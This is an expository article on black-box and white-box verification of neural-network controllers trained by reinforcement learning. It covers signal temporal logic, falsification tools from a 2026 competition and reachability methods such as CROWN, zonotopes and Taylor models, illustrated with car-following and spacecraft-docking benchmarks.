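# White-box and black-box verification of controllers, and the case for black-box testing of neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning

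## Controllers, simulators and requirements

Cyber-physical systems, such as cars with cruise control, aircraft on autopilot and pacemakers, use software to act on a physical process. The controller reads the state of the process and computes the next command. Engineers have two broad ways to check that the whole system meets its requirements before people depend on it. In white-box methods, they analyze the equations of the process and the code or weights of the controller. In black-box methods, they run the system, usually in a simulator, and search for a run that violates a requirement. Choosing between the two has become harder now that some controllers are neural networks, whose weights are hard to reason about even with full access to them.

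### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The differential equation x' = f(x, u) gives the state's rate of change as a function of the state and the control input u, which the controller supplies.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a yearly friendly competition between tools that verify neural-network controllers. In one typical benchmark, one car follows another. The plant is the motion of both cars. The controller is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. It reads the follower's speed, the gap, the difference in speed and two settings, and outputs an acceleration command. The command changes the gap, which the controller then reads again, so the plant and controller form a closed loop. The requirement, here a safe distance,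 applies to the whole loop because the distance depends on the cars' motion as well as the network's commands.

Checking a controller is harder than it looks because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) points out that a car heading for an obstacle may not have hit anything yet but may already be going too fast to brake in time. The command that made the crash unavoidable came several steps earlier, when nothing was visibly wrong.

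A digital controller reads the state once per control period (0.1 seconds for the following car), computes u, and holds that value until the next reading. Between readings the plant keeps moving under a fixed command, and the requirement has to hold then too. The model has to include the control period, because leaving it out can change the result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller sampled every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range in time. The developers of a fourth tool, immrax, modelled the same network as if it updated continuously, and found a run that missed the range.

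### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Engineers can write a controller by hand or use reinforcement learning to train a neural network by trial and error in a simulator. A controller trained this way is a policy, which maps states or sensor observations to actions. During training, the simulator places the plant in a starting state. In each control period, the network outputs an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the outcome. After a batch of these steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. The next batch starts with the adjusted network.

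In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) train spacecraft controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training takes many trials. Kresse and colleagues, who also used PPO, trained each of their spacecraft controllers for two million one-second steps, or about 23 days of simulated flight.

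The designer expresses the desired behaviour through a reward function, which is weaker than a requirement because it penalises violations without ruling them out. For a car-following task, Kresse and colleagues' reward function gives up to 10 points per step for gentle commands and deducts 2,000 for a collision. At ten steps per second, that deduction equals the most that gentle commands can earn in 20 seconds. Each of the five controllers trained on this reward collided in between 12 and 33 per cent of its 1,000 sampled runs. These collisions were avoidable, since runs sampled in the same way contained none after repairs guided by a verification tool.

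### Two questions about a system

A system with a high average reward may still violate its requirement on some runs. Verification means trying to prove that every allowed run of a model satisfies the requirement, while falsification means searching for one run that violates it.

An allowed run starts from a state in a given initial set, and any external signals, such as a driver's pedal inputs or the speed of the car ahead, stay within given ranges. These signals are inputs to the whole closed loop, unlike the control input u, which passes between controller and plant inside it. A counterexample is an initial state and an input signal whose run violates the requirement. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) note in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that engineers can use a counterexample to correct the fault.

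Either all allowed runs of a model are safe, or at least one is unsafe. A single unsafe run proves the model unsafe, but simulation cannot prove it safe when the initial set fills a continuous range, because there are infinitely many starting states to test. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) therefore places falsification, the search for an unsafe run, among the validation methods that give weaker guarantees than verification. Whether all runs are safe and whether one is unsafe can both be asked with or without access to the system's equations.

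### Requirements as formulas

Both questions need a requirement precise enough for a computer to evaluate on a run, and "don't go too fast" will not do. The usual language in this field is signal temporal logic (STL), which Manganaris and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. An STL formula starts from inequalities on the signals of a run, each arranged so that some quantity h has to be at least zero. "Speed at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Formulas combine through "not", "and" and "or", and through operators that refer to a window of time:

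- always[0,20] φ demands that φ hold at every moment of the first 20 seconds;
- eventually[0,20] φ demands that φ hold at one moment of the first 20 seconds, at least.

The operators can be nested, as in "always, if the temperature passes the limit, then eventually within five seconds it is back below", which has an "eventually" inside an "always". "Always" and "eventually" can both be derived from a third operator, "until".

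On a given run a formula is either true or false. It also has a robustness value, a number that measures how far the run is from violating it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which follow the structure of the formula:

- For an inequality h ≥ 0, the robustness value is simply h at that moment.
- For "not φ", it is the value of φ with the sign reversed.
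- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values; for "φ or ψ", the larger.
- For "always φ", it is the smallest value that φ takes anywhere in the window.
- For "eventually φ", it is the largest value that φ takes anywhere in the window.

A positive robustness value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the run violates it. The rule for "always" applies the rule for "and" to every moment in the window, so the worst moment determines the value for the whole run. The robustness value of an STL formula is a property of one run and one requirement, whereas in work on neural networks, "robustness" more often means that small changes to a network's input leave its output nearly unchanged.

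Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues apply the rules to a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, takes throttle and brake as input signals, and must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. In one run, the throttle is fully open early on and closed later, and the car peaks at 119.6 inside the window, for a value of about 0.4. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the formula covers only the first 20 seconds. Full throttle throughout takes the car to 120.2 at the 20-second mark, so the value is about −0.2 and the throttle signal is a counterexample. Unlike a true-or-false verdict, the robustness value shows how narrowly the first run passed, which is why most falsification tools search for counterexamples by trying inputs that lower it.

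### The spacecraft docking benchmark

Another benchmark from the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report brings all these parts together on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A spacecraft called the deputy has to approach a passive one, the chief, in a plane. The chief sits at the origin. The deputy's state consists of four numbers: its position (p, q) in metres and its velocity along each axis in metres per second. Its thrusters apply forces F₁ and F₂, and the motion follows the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation for two craft in neighbouring orbits:

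p'' = 3n²p + 2nq' + F₁/m

q'' = −2np' + F₂/m

In this relatively simple plant, m is the deputy's mass, 12 kilograms, and n is the chief's orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes.

The controller reads position and velocity once a second. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons with the tanh activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve, and a linear output layer that produces the two thrust commands. It has about 67,600 weights and biases, not counting the scaling of inputs and outputs. The network does not receive the current speed limit, so any tendency to obey it comes from training, where the reward for the docking task includes terms for success or failure, progress towards the chief, thrust use and breaking the limit.

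The limit is the requirement. For 40 seconds the deputy's speed has to stay at or below 0.2 + 2n × distance, where distance runs from deputy to chief. In STL:

always[0,40] (0.2 + 2n × distance − speed ≥ 0)

The rule comes from a family of docking tasks for safe reinforcement learning described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025). It is meant to keep the deputy controllable and prevent collisions, according to *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which puts the cost of building and launching a spacecraft at hundreds of millions of dollars. The constant 0.2 is the highest speed at which the deputy may dock, and the second term allows higher speeds further out. The 40 seconds cover only the start of the manoeuvre. Kresse and colleagues ran their own docking controllers from a somewhat larger initial set and needed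 more than 850 one-second steps before every possible run had arrived.

Mandal and colleagues add a requirement of the other kind, that the deputy must eventually be within 0.35 metres of the chief along both axes at once. By the rules above, the robustness value is the maximum over time of min(0.35 − |p|, 0.35 − |q|). If a run reaches its maximum at (0.2, 0.5), its robustness value is −0.15, because |q| exceeds the limit by 0.15 metres. The competition includes only the speed requirement.

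In the competition, each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. The starting speed is closest to the limit at the corner (70, 70) with both velocity components at full magnitude. The distance there is about 99 metres, which gives a limit of about 0.403 metres per second, and the speed is 0.28 times the square root of two, or about 0.396. Every allowed run therefore starts within the limit, with a margin of at least about 0.007 metres per second. The robustness value of a run is its smallest margin over the 40 seconds, so no controller can score above about 0.007 from this start.

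The equations of motion can be solved for a deputy that starts at (70, 70) with its thrusters off. If both velocity components are +0.28, the deputy moves away from the chief and the speed limit rises faster than its speed. The margin grows from the start, so the robustness value is the initial margin of 0.007. If both components are −0.28, the deputy drifts towards the chief at nearly constant speed while the limit falls. The margin reaches zero after a little over 11 seconds and is about −0.019 after 40, so this initial state is a counterexample for a controller that never fires the thrusters.

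A bad command can push the deputy over the speed limit faster. Kresse and colleagues limit each thrust component to one newton, which is enough to change the deputy's speed by about 0.083 metres per second in one control period, more than ten times the margin. If the deputy has the same outward-moving start and applies full outward thrust along one axis, its speed after one second is about 0.459 metres per second, above the limit of about 0.404.

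The trained network rarely, if ever, makes such crude mistakes. Kresse and colleagues sampled runs of the competition's controller from a region that contains the benchmark's entire initial set, and every run was safe. They also started 1,000 runs of the same controller on a circle 130 metres from the chief, and 4.8 per cent of those were unsafe. No tool in the 2026 competition proved that the controller is safe from every state in the benchmark's initial set.

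## What white-box, grey-box and black-box assume

The tools that failed to prove the docking controller safe had access to every weight of the network and the equations of motion. A team that buys a controller from a supplier may get neither. Researchers use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box to describe what information the checker has. But they don't all define these terms the same way, and a common definition of "black box" covers two situations that call for different methods.

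### What the checker may use

A white-box checker may use everything in the table below. A black-box checker may only choose inputs, run the system and observe outputs. A grey-box checker uses some internal information but not all of it.

| What the checker may use | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller weights or code | yes | perhaps | no |
| Plant equations | yes | perhaps | no |
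| Gradients computed from weights or equations | yes | perhaps | no |
| Neuron activations during a run | yes | perhaps | no |
| Setting the simulator to a chosen state mid-run | yes | perhaps | depends on the method |
| Choosing inputs and recording outputs | yes | yes | yes |

A gradient gives the rate at which a result changes for a small change in each input. In the docking benchmark, a white-box checker can compute the gradient of the robustness value with respect to the four starting coordinates by applying the chain rule to the network and the equations of motion. A black-box checker can only estimate this gradient, which takes five runs, one from the given start and one more after nudging each coordinate. The number of runs grows with the number of inputs, so a signal described by 200 numbers needs 201 runs for a single estimate.

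Activations are the outputs of the neurons, 512 of them in the hidden layers of the docking network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a falsification tool for neural controllers that chooses where to search next partly by coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal activity the tests have exercised. Such a tool is grey-box because it uses the network's activations but proves nothing from the weights.

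Black-box methods also differ in how much control they need over the simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts search algorithms partly by this requirement. Optimisers need the least control. They submit an input signal and get back one number, such as the robustness value, without observing the state. Methods that use reinforcement learning to train an adversary usually need to observe the state, reset the simulator and advance it step by step. Path planners, which assemble a failing run from segments, mostly need to restore a chosen state or replay a segment exactly.

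All of these count as black-box in the survey because Corso and colleagues separate the system, such as a test vehicle, from its environment, such as the pedestrians around it. A method can treat the vehicle as a black box and still read the positions of everything on the road.

### Three published definitions

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model "is not known or is too complex to explicitly reason about". A white-box system is one that can be described analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a grey-box system lies between the two. They add that a tester may treat a white-box system as a black box when knowledge of its design does not help. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, is stricter and describes the methods as assuming no knowledge of the design.

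*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) repeats the two-part definition and adds that only input-output behaviour is observable. This is true of a system whose model is unknown, but not of one that is merely too complex, since anyone with the network's file can read its weights. In the paper's own procedure, the policy is a black box only to the regulator, who writes requirements in signal temporal logic and scores recorded runs of a robot's policy without any access to the policy itself. The designer, who does have access, then retrains it.

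Sakano and colleagues' regulator also does less than a black-box tester could. In one case study, a policy drives around a track in the racing game Mario Kart. They record 100 runs with the goal and surroundings fixed, but do not search for conditions under which the policy fails. They call this verification, although it checks only a sample of runs and proves nothing about the rest.

In *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, Yang and Ozay (2021) replace the single label with a comparison table with separate columns for which component is known, which inputs the method manipulates, and whether a failure means a wrong output from one component or a violation by the whole system. The inputs are errors in what the controller observes and disturbances that act directly on the plant, such as other agents' actions.

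Adversarial learning looks for small changes to a network's input that alter its output. In the table, it assumes knowledge of the controller, manipulates the observations and counts failures of the component. Ordinary falsification assumes no knowledge of the plant or the controller, manipulates both kinds of input and counts failures of the whole system. Yang and Ozay's method differs from ordinary falsification in that it assumes knowledge of the plant.

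They call this combination of a known plant and an unknown controller "grey-box". They note that an earlier paper used the same word for an unknown system whose behaviour the search approximates with local linear models as it runs. Listing the known parts of a system is therefore much more informative than calling it "grey-box", and can be done for any system.

### Inaccessible, or accessible but not understood

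The phrase "not known or too complex" combines two largely unrelated conditions. A controller may be inaccessible because the supplier keeps the code and the tester has only a sealed unit to run. Or it may be accessible but not understood, because the tester has the weights but nobody can tell from reading them what the controller will do. A ten-line control rule inside a sealed unit is inaccessible, although any engineer who saw it would understand it. The docking network is accessible but not understood, as is nearly every policy in the hands of the team that trained it.

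A program can compute bounds from weights that nobody understands. For example, if a neuron outputs tanh(2a − b), where a and b are both between 0 and 1, then 2a − b is between −1 and 2, so the output is between about −0.76 and 0.96. This bound holds for every allowed input, and finding it doesn't require knowing what the neuron is for.

Whether such arithmetic gives useful bounds for a whole network in a closed loop depends on the tools, the network and the requirement. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this kind of analysis. The docking controller is far smaller, and every tool still failed on it, though the tools had to account for 40 seconds of motion as well as bound the network's outputs. Better tools might make more controllers analysable, but a tester could not use them without the weights, which a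 supplier may refuse to hand over.

"Black box" can mean that nobody understands the network or that nobody can access its weights. Learned controllers are black boxes in the first sense, but access to their weights makes it possible to check them in ways other than running them. The familiar argument that learned controllers can be checked only by running them, because they are black boxes, therefore confuses the two meanings.

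A better argument for black-box testing when the weights are available is that using them would take more effort than the results justify. This is a claim about particular tools and systems, so evidence can support or weaken it. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes the choice as giving up formal guarantees in exchange for scalability. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and Kavraki, 2024) also treats the neural controller as a black box by choice, which lets its method be applied to any type of controller. The paper measures the computation required by how often the search has to run the network.

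### Cases that fit no single label

The designer in the Mario Kart study has the policy's weights, but the plant is a video game whose physics exists as program code, and nobody has written it out in the form x' = f(x, u). With the weights alone, the designer could try to prove properties of the network, such as that it never steers left for a given range of observations. Proving that the car stays on the road would also require equations for how the car moves. Only the controller is therefore white-box, not the closed loop. The same is true of many robot policies trained in complex physics simulators.

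Yang and Ozay study the opposite case, in which the plant is known but the controller is proprietary. They use the plant equations to work backwards from unsafe states to the observations at which the controller's decision matters most. They then query the controller at those observations.

This requires a tester who can disconnect the controller from the plant and feed it any observation, including ones that no run of the closed loop has produced. The controller must also be static, which means that its output depends only on the latest observation and not on anything it has stored. A tester cannot confirm that with a finite number of queries, so somebody who knows the controller's internal design has to vouch for it.

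Hardware-in-the-loop testing is harder to classify as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated plant, so the controller's code runs on the processor that the vehicle will use. They may have the weights and the equations, but these don't describe the device's delays, rounding or operating system. A proof about the weights applies to the device only if the model includes those effects.

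Black-box testing gets harder as well. The simulated plant has to keep pace with the real computer, so a 40-second docking run takes 40 seconds, and 1,500 of them take almost 17 hours. Small variations in timing can make two runs with the same inputs differ. It may be impossible to restore the computer to an arbitrary state halfway through a run, which would rule out most path planners.

### ATheNA and knowledge from outside the loop

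Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, present a tool called ATheNA and describe it as black-box. ATheNA generates an input signal, runs the simulator, computes a fitness value and uses that value to choose the next input. The fitness value is the number that the search tries to lower, and it has two parts:

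f = p · f_a + (1 − p) · f_m

The automatic part, f_a, comes from the requirement and can be the ordinary robustness value. Engineers write the manual part, f_m. The weight p, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts.

Formica and colleagues give the average brake input minus the average throttle input as a possible f_m for a limit on a car's speed. With this function, the search favours hard acceleration without braking. Writing the function requires only a driver's knowledge of cars and no information from inside the model.

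*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of the 2026 competition's falsification category, states that ATheNA's developers wrote a manual function for each model and requirement by "reverse-engineering the model". One requirement for the simulated car with the automatic transmission is that first gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds. ATheNA's manual function for it favours inputs whose first three throttle settings are close to 35, 0 and 50 per cent, which a driver would be unlikely to guess. The weight p was zero, so the search used only the manual function and ignored the robustness value.

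Using inside knowledge, ATheNA had mixed results against uniform random testing in the part of the competition where each team chose the shape of its own input signals. It violated the first-gear requirement in 5 of 10 trials, against 1 of 10 for random testing. On the same requirement for fourth gear, again with p at zero, ATheNA failed in all 10 trials and random testing succeeded in 3. For the same car's speed limit of 120, the manual function correctly favoured high throttle and no brake, but ATheNA still found no violation in any trial. The comparison is rough because the teams' signal shapes may have differed, but it fits Formica and colleagues' own warning that a hand-written function is biased and can concentrate the search where there are no failures.

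ATheNA's loop is black-box because it only runs the model and reads signals, but the whole procedure, including the engineers' preparation, is grey-box. In their 2022 evaluation, Formica and colleagues also reverse-engineered the benchmark models, and the combined fitness function produced 7.9 or 11.9 per cent more failure-revealing tests than the automatic one alone, depending on how they combined the two parts. A tester who cannot see inside the controller could still write fitness functions from general knowledge, but should not expect the same gain.

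Another entrant, GLLMPro, raises the same difficulty even though nobody looked inside the model. It uses GPT-5, a large language model, to propose inputs, and Khandait and colleagues describe it as black-box. Its prompts include the requirement and keep the original signal names. In all 10 trials, its first simulation violated the speed requirement. Full throttle is an obvious thing to try when an input is called throttle and the requirement limits speed, and GPT-5's training data may also include the benchmark, which has been public for over a decade. The tool has black-box access to the car model, but it also has plenty of prior knowledge about cars. These trials don't show how well it would do on a system with unfamiliar physics and meaningless signal names.

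### What black-box methods still assume

A black-box method asks for little information about the system, but it asks a good deal of the test set-up.

Black-box testing needs runs that the tester can restart and repeat. A search works by comparing runs, so a difference between two results should come from the difference between their inputs. Sakano and colleagues' driving policy chooses its actions partly at random and produces a different run each time under identical settings. If a run of such a policy violates a requirement, the same inputs may give a safe run on the next attempt. Recording the random seed and treating it as another input solves this problem in simulation, if the tester can control the seed. Corso and colleagues note that some search methods tolerate randomness, but most path planners do not handle it naturally.

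Runs also have to be fast. The competition allowed 1,500 simulations per trial. Formica and colleagues timed the transmission model at 0.36 seconds per run on a laptop, so a full trial needs about nine minutes of simulation. Khandait and colleagues mention industrial models that take hours per run. At one hour per run, a trial of 1,500 would take about two months.

The inputs must be bounded and described by finitely many numbers. A throttle signal has a value at every instant, and no search can choose all of those values one by one, so the tester picks a few control points and a rule for filling in the rest. Formica and colleagues illustrate this with seven points for the throttle and three for the brake, joined by smooth curves, so the search handles ten numbers.

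That choice can decide whether a search finds a violation. In the 2026 results, a search algorithm called Part-X found no violation of the first-gear requirement in 10 trials with smooth curves. With signals that jump from one constant value to the next, it found one in all 10 trials, after about 13 simulations on average. The competition's rules allowed jumps in both cases, but a search limited to smooth curves could not have produced them, however long it ran.

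The tester must be able to tell whether a run meets the requirement, so the simulator has to output every signal the requirement uses, often enough to catch a brief violation. The tool FalCAuN checks signals only at separate instants, and the organisers could not confirm some of its counterexamples. The tool can report a false failure if an event that must eventually happen does so between two of those instants.

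For some requirements, testing cannot show a violation, however often the tester samples. For example, if a spacecraft must eventually dock but has no deadline, no finite run can violate the requirement, because the spacecraft might still dock later. Corso and colleagues note that showing such a violation takes a formal argument. Testers avoid this problem by adding a deadline, which changes the requirement.

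Finally, the simulator has to resemble the real system closely enough that failures found in the simulator also occur in the real system. White-box proofs depend on their models in the same way. Yang and Ozay show what is needed to guarantee that a model's failures also occur in the true system. In their example, the true next state is x + u + w + log(x) + u² + u·cos(w), where x is the state, u the control input and w the disturbance. Their simple model keeps x + u + w and replaces the other terms with two unknowns, p for log(x) + u² and q for u·cos(w), each with a range wide enough to contain the terms it replaces. They then look for a way of choosing disturbances that forces a violation whatever values p and q take, and prove that it also forces a violation in the true system. However, someone has to supply the ranges, because a tester who can only run a simulator cannot derive them from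 it.

### The attacker's access

Security researchers also use the terms white-box and black-box, often to describe what an attacker knows. According to Yang and Ozay, attacks on neural networks usually require knowledge of the network. Attackers without that knowledge mostly rely on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool another trained for a similar task.

The information a checker uses should not depend on what an attacker knows. Suppose an attacker can shift a car's distance reading by up to half a metre. A proof that the car stays safe under every such shift holds whether or not the attacker knows the controller's weights, because the weights only help an attacker find dangerous shifts and don't change which shifts are dangerous.

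A black-box search gives weaker protection, because an attacker with a stolen copy of the weights can compute gradients and may find a failure that the manufacturer's search missed. *RampoNN* (2025) notes that fuzzing, the automatic generation of many test inputs to expose faults, largely treats the controller and the physics as a black box when applied to cyber-physical systems, and makes no use of the structure of the control software. An outside tester may have no alternative, but a manufacturer has access to that structure, and the need to keep it secret from attackers is no reason to leave it out of the company's own checks.

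## How white-box verification works

When the plant and the controller are both simple formulas, a proof can take one line. Suppose a plant has one state variable, x, and its next state is x⁺ = x + u, where u is the control input. If the controller is u = −x/2, then x⁺ = x − x/2 = x/2. The state halves every control period, so it converges to zero from every initial state, which no number of simulations could prove.

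Now replace the controller with a small neural network. Its two neurons use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 this gives −3 + 0 = −3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. The network computes u = −x, so the next state is always exactly zero. This is easy to see with two neurons, but not with the 512 in the docking network. Verification tools therefore work with a whole set of states at once instead of trying to simplify the network. They compute a range that is certain to contain every command the network could give for those states, then do the same for the plant's motion.

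Reachability analysis concerns the reachable set, which is the set of all states that the closed loop can be in at a given time. Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger.

### One small network, bounded in three ways

Let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, replaces every quantity with its range. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 0] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1], and x + u lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. Repeating the calculation from [−2, 2] gives [−4, 4], so the bound doubles each period while the true state stays at zero.

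The range for u is exact here, because −x takes every value in [−1, 1]. The error comes from the final addition, which allows x = 1 and u = 1 together, although u is −1 when x is 1.

Linear relaxation preserves part of the link between x and u. It bounds each neuron by two straight lines instead of two constants. For an input z in [−1, 1], ReLU(z) is never below z/2 or above (z + 1)/2. Putting x and −x in place of z gives:

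x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

−x/2 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The command u is largest when ReLU(x) is smallest and ReLU(−x) is largest, so u ≤ −x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = −x + 1/2. Similarly, u ≥ −(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = −x − 1/2. Adding x to both bounds cancels the x terms, which leaves −1/2 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 1/2. The next period gives [−1/4, 1/4]. The bound now halves each period, which proves convergence.

Splitting the initial set at zero removes the remaining error. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is exactly x and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so u = −x and x⁺ = x − x = 0. On [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x, so u is again −x and x⁺ is again 0. This works only if the calculation keeps u as the expression −x. If it keeps only an interval for u, the piece [0, 1] gives u in [−1, 0] and x⁺ in [−1, 1].

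| Method | Range found for u | Range found for x⁺ | After five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−32, 32] |
| Linear relaxation, lower slopes of 1/2 | [−3/2, 3/2] | [−1/2, 1/2] | [−1/32, 1/32] |
| Split at 0, u kept as an expression in x | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 |

Linear relaxation gives a wider range for the command u than interval arithmetic does, but its range for the next state is only a quarter as wide. In a closed loop, tracking how the command depends on the state can matter more than finding a tight range for the command alone.

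### Bounding a network with many layers

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, a linear relaxation method for networks of any depth, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They tested it on image classifiers, but two tools in the 2026 competition for neural controllers, CROWN-Reach and immrax, use it to bound the controller's outputs.

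CROWN first computes a range [L, U] for the input z of each neuron, one layer at a time. If the range for a ReLU neuron doesn't include zero, the neuron's output is exactly z or exactly 0, so there is no error. Otherwise, the upper bound is the line from 0 at z = L to U at z = U, which has slope U/(U − L). The lower bound is the line az, where a can be any number from 0 to 1.

The tanh function in the docking network needs different lines. For inputs between 0 and 1, the curve bends downwards, so the straight line joining its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at 0.5, this gives

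0.762z ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.786z + 0.069

with rounded coefficients. The gap between the lines is less than 0.1 everywhere, whereas interval arithmetic allows anything from 0 to 0.762.

CROWN then works back from the output to the input. To compute an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. In the example, ReLU(x) has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound on u used the lower line. The result is two linear functions of the network's inputs that bound each output from above and below.

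Any lower slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if U is at least as large as |L|, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the curve. On large ReLU classifiers, their rule certified perturbations 19 to 26 per cent larger than those certified by an earlier method that used a = U/(U − L). It does worse in the two-neuron example, where it sets both slopes to 1. The upper bound on x⁺ then becomes (1 − x)/2, which reaches 1 at x = −1, and the full range is [−1, 1] instead of [−1/2, 1/2]. The lines that fit each neuron best may not give the best bound for the loop, so a tool can try several slopes and keep the tightest result.

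Other tools describe sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own variable that ranges from −1 to 1. The docking benchmark's initial set is centred at (88, 88, 0, 0) and has one generator per coordinate, with length 18 metres for each position and 0.28 metres per second for each velocity.

In the two-neuron example, let x = s, with s between −1 and 1. Each ReLU becomes a line of slope 1/2 plus an error with a new symbol:

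ReLU(x) = s/2 + 1/4 + t₁/4

ReLU(−x) = −s/2 + 1/4 + t₂/4

Then u = −s + (t₂ − t₁)/4, and s cancels in x + u, so the range is again [−1/2, 1/2]. Multiplying by weights and adding biases turns one zonotope exactly into another, so only the activation functions introduce error (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021, *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*). The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of symbols and can therefore describe curved sets.

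Some methods avoid this error. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV, a tool that can compute either an exact output set or an over-approximation. Another exact approach adds a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU neuron that could be on or off, then solves for the largest possible output. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) use the term "combinatorial" for methods that encode the network and the plant as such problems. They find these methods more precise than those that propagate sets but far more computationally demanding, since each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases.

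### Enclosing the plant's motion

In the example, the plant jumped from one state to the next. For a real plant, a tool has to enclose all the states the plant passes through during a control period, usually without a formula for the solution of x' = f(x, u).

Many tools use Taylor models for this. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. Suppose the plant is x' = −x + u, the controller holds u at zero for 0.1 seconds, and the initial state x₀ lies in [−1, 1]. A tool could propose the enclosure

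x(t) = x₀(1 − t) ± 0.006

and then check it without solving the equation. The true solution satisfies x(t) = x₀ minus the integral of x from 0 to t. Putting the proposed enclosure into that integral gives x₀(1 − t) + x₀t²/2 ± 0.006t. For t up to 0.1, the last two terms add up to at most 0.005 + 0.0006 = 0.0056. This is within the proposed 0.006, so the calculation returns a set inside the one it started from, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution lies there too. At t = 0.1 the enclosure is 0.9x₀ ± 0.006, and the true state is about 0.905x₀.

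The polynomial keeps the dependence on x₀, as the zonotope symbols did, so later steps can still cancel terms. If the remainder fails the check, the tool can try a larger remainder, a shorter time step or a higher-degree polynomial.

A higher degree doesn't always help. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. Its Taylor series around zero is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, and at x = 1 each term is 25 times larger in magnitude than the one before. The degree-10 polynomial equals −9,390,024 there, while the function equals 1/26. The resulting enclosure is about 30 million times wider than the true range.

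The Taylor series works well on a narrow enough interval, but for the function above it converges only when |x| is below 0.2. Similar problems arise with some drag and gravity terms, and with the smooth switches that some controllers use to blend one mode into another. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval rather than around its midpoint. At the same degree, their enclosure is only 1.3 times wider than the true range.

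### Joining the network and the plant

Schilling and colleagues give an algorithm that alternates between the network and the plant. In each control period it does the following:

1. It takes the Taylor model that encloses the current states and converts it to a zonotope.
2. It passes the zonotope through the network, layer by layer, which gives a second zonotope containing every possible command.
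3. It converts the commands to a Taylor model and joins this to the Taylor model of the states.
4. It encloses the plant's motion for one period, with the commands held constant. The enclosure at the end of the period is the starting point for the next.

Precision is most easily lost in the conversions. Suppose the reachable set starts as an upright square, the plant rotates it by 45 degrees every period, and the tool puts an upright box around the result at the end of each period. Each box has sides √2 times as long as the last, so after ten periods the sides are 32 times as long as the original square's, although the true set has not grown. This is called the wrapping effect.

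Schilling and colleagues reduce the loss by choosing a form of zonotope that converts to a Taylor model exactly. To convert a Taylor model to a zonotope, they keep the linear terms of each polynomial as generators and enclose only the rest in a box. For example, a term 0.6a², with a between −1 and 1, lies between 0 and 0.6, so it becomes 0.3 ± 0.3. They keep the Taylor model of the states from one period to the next and replace only the commands, which preserves the relations between state variables.

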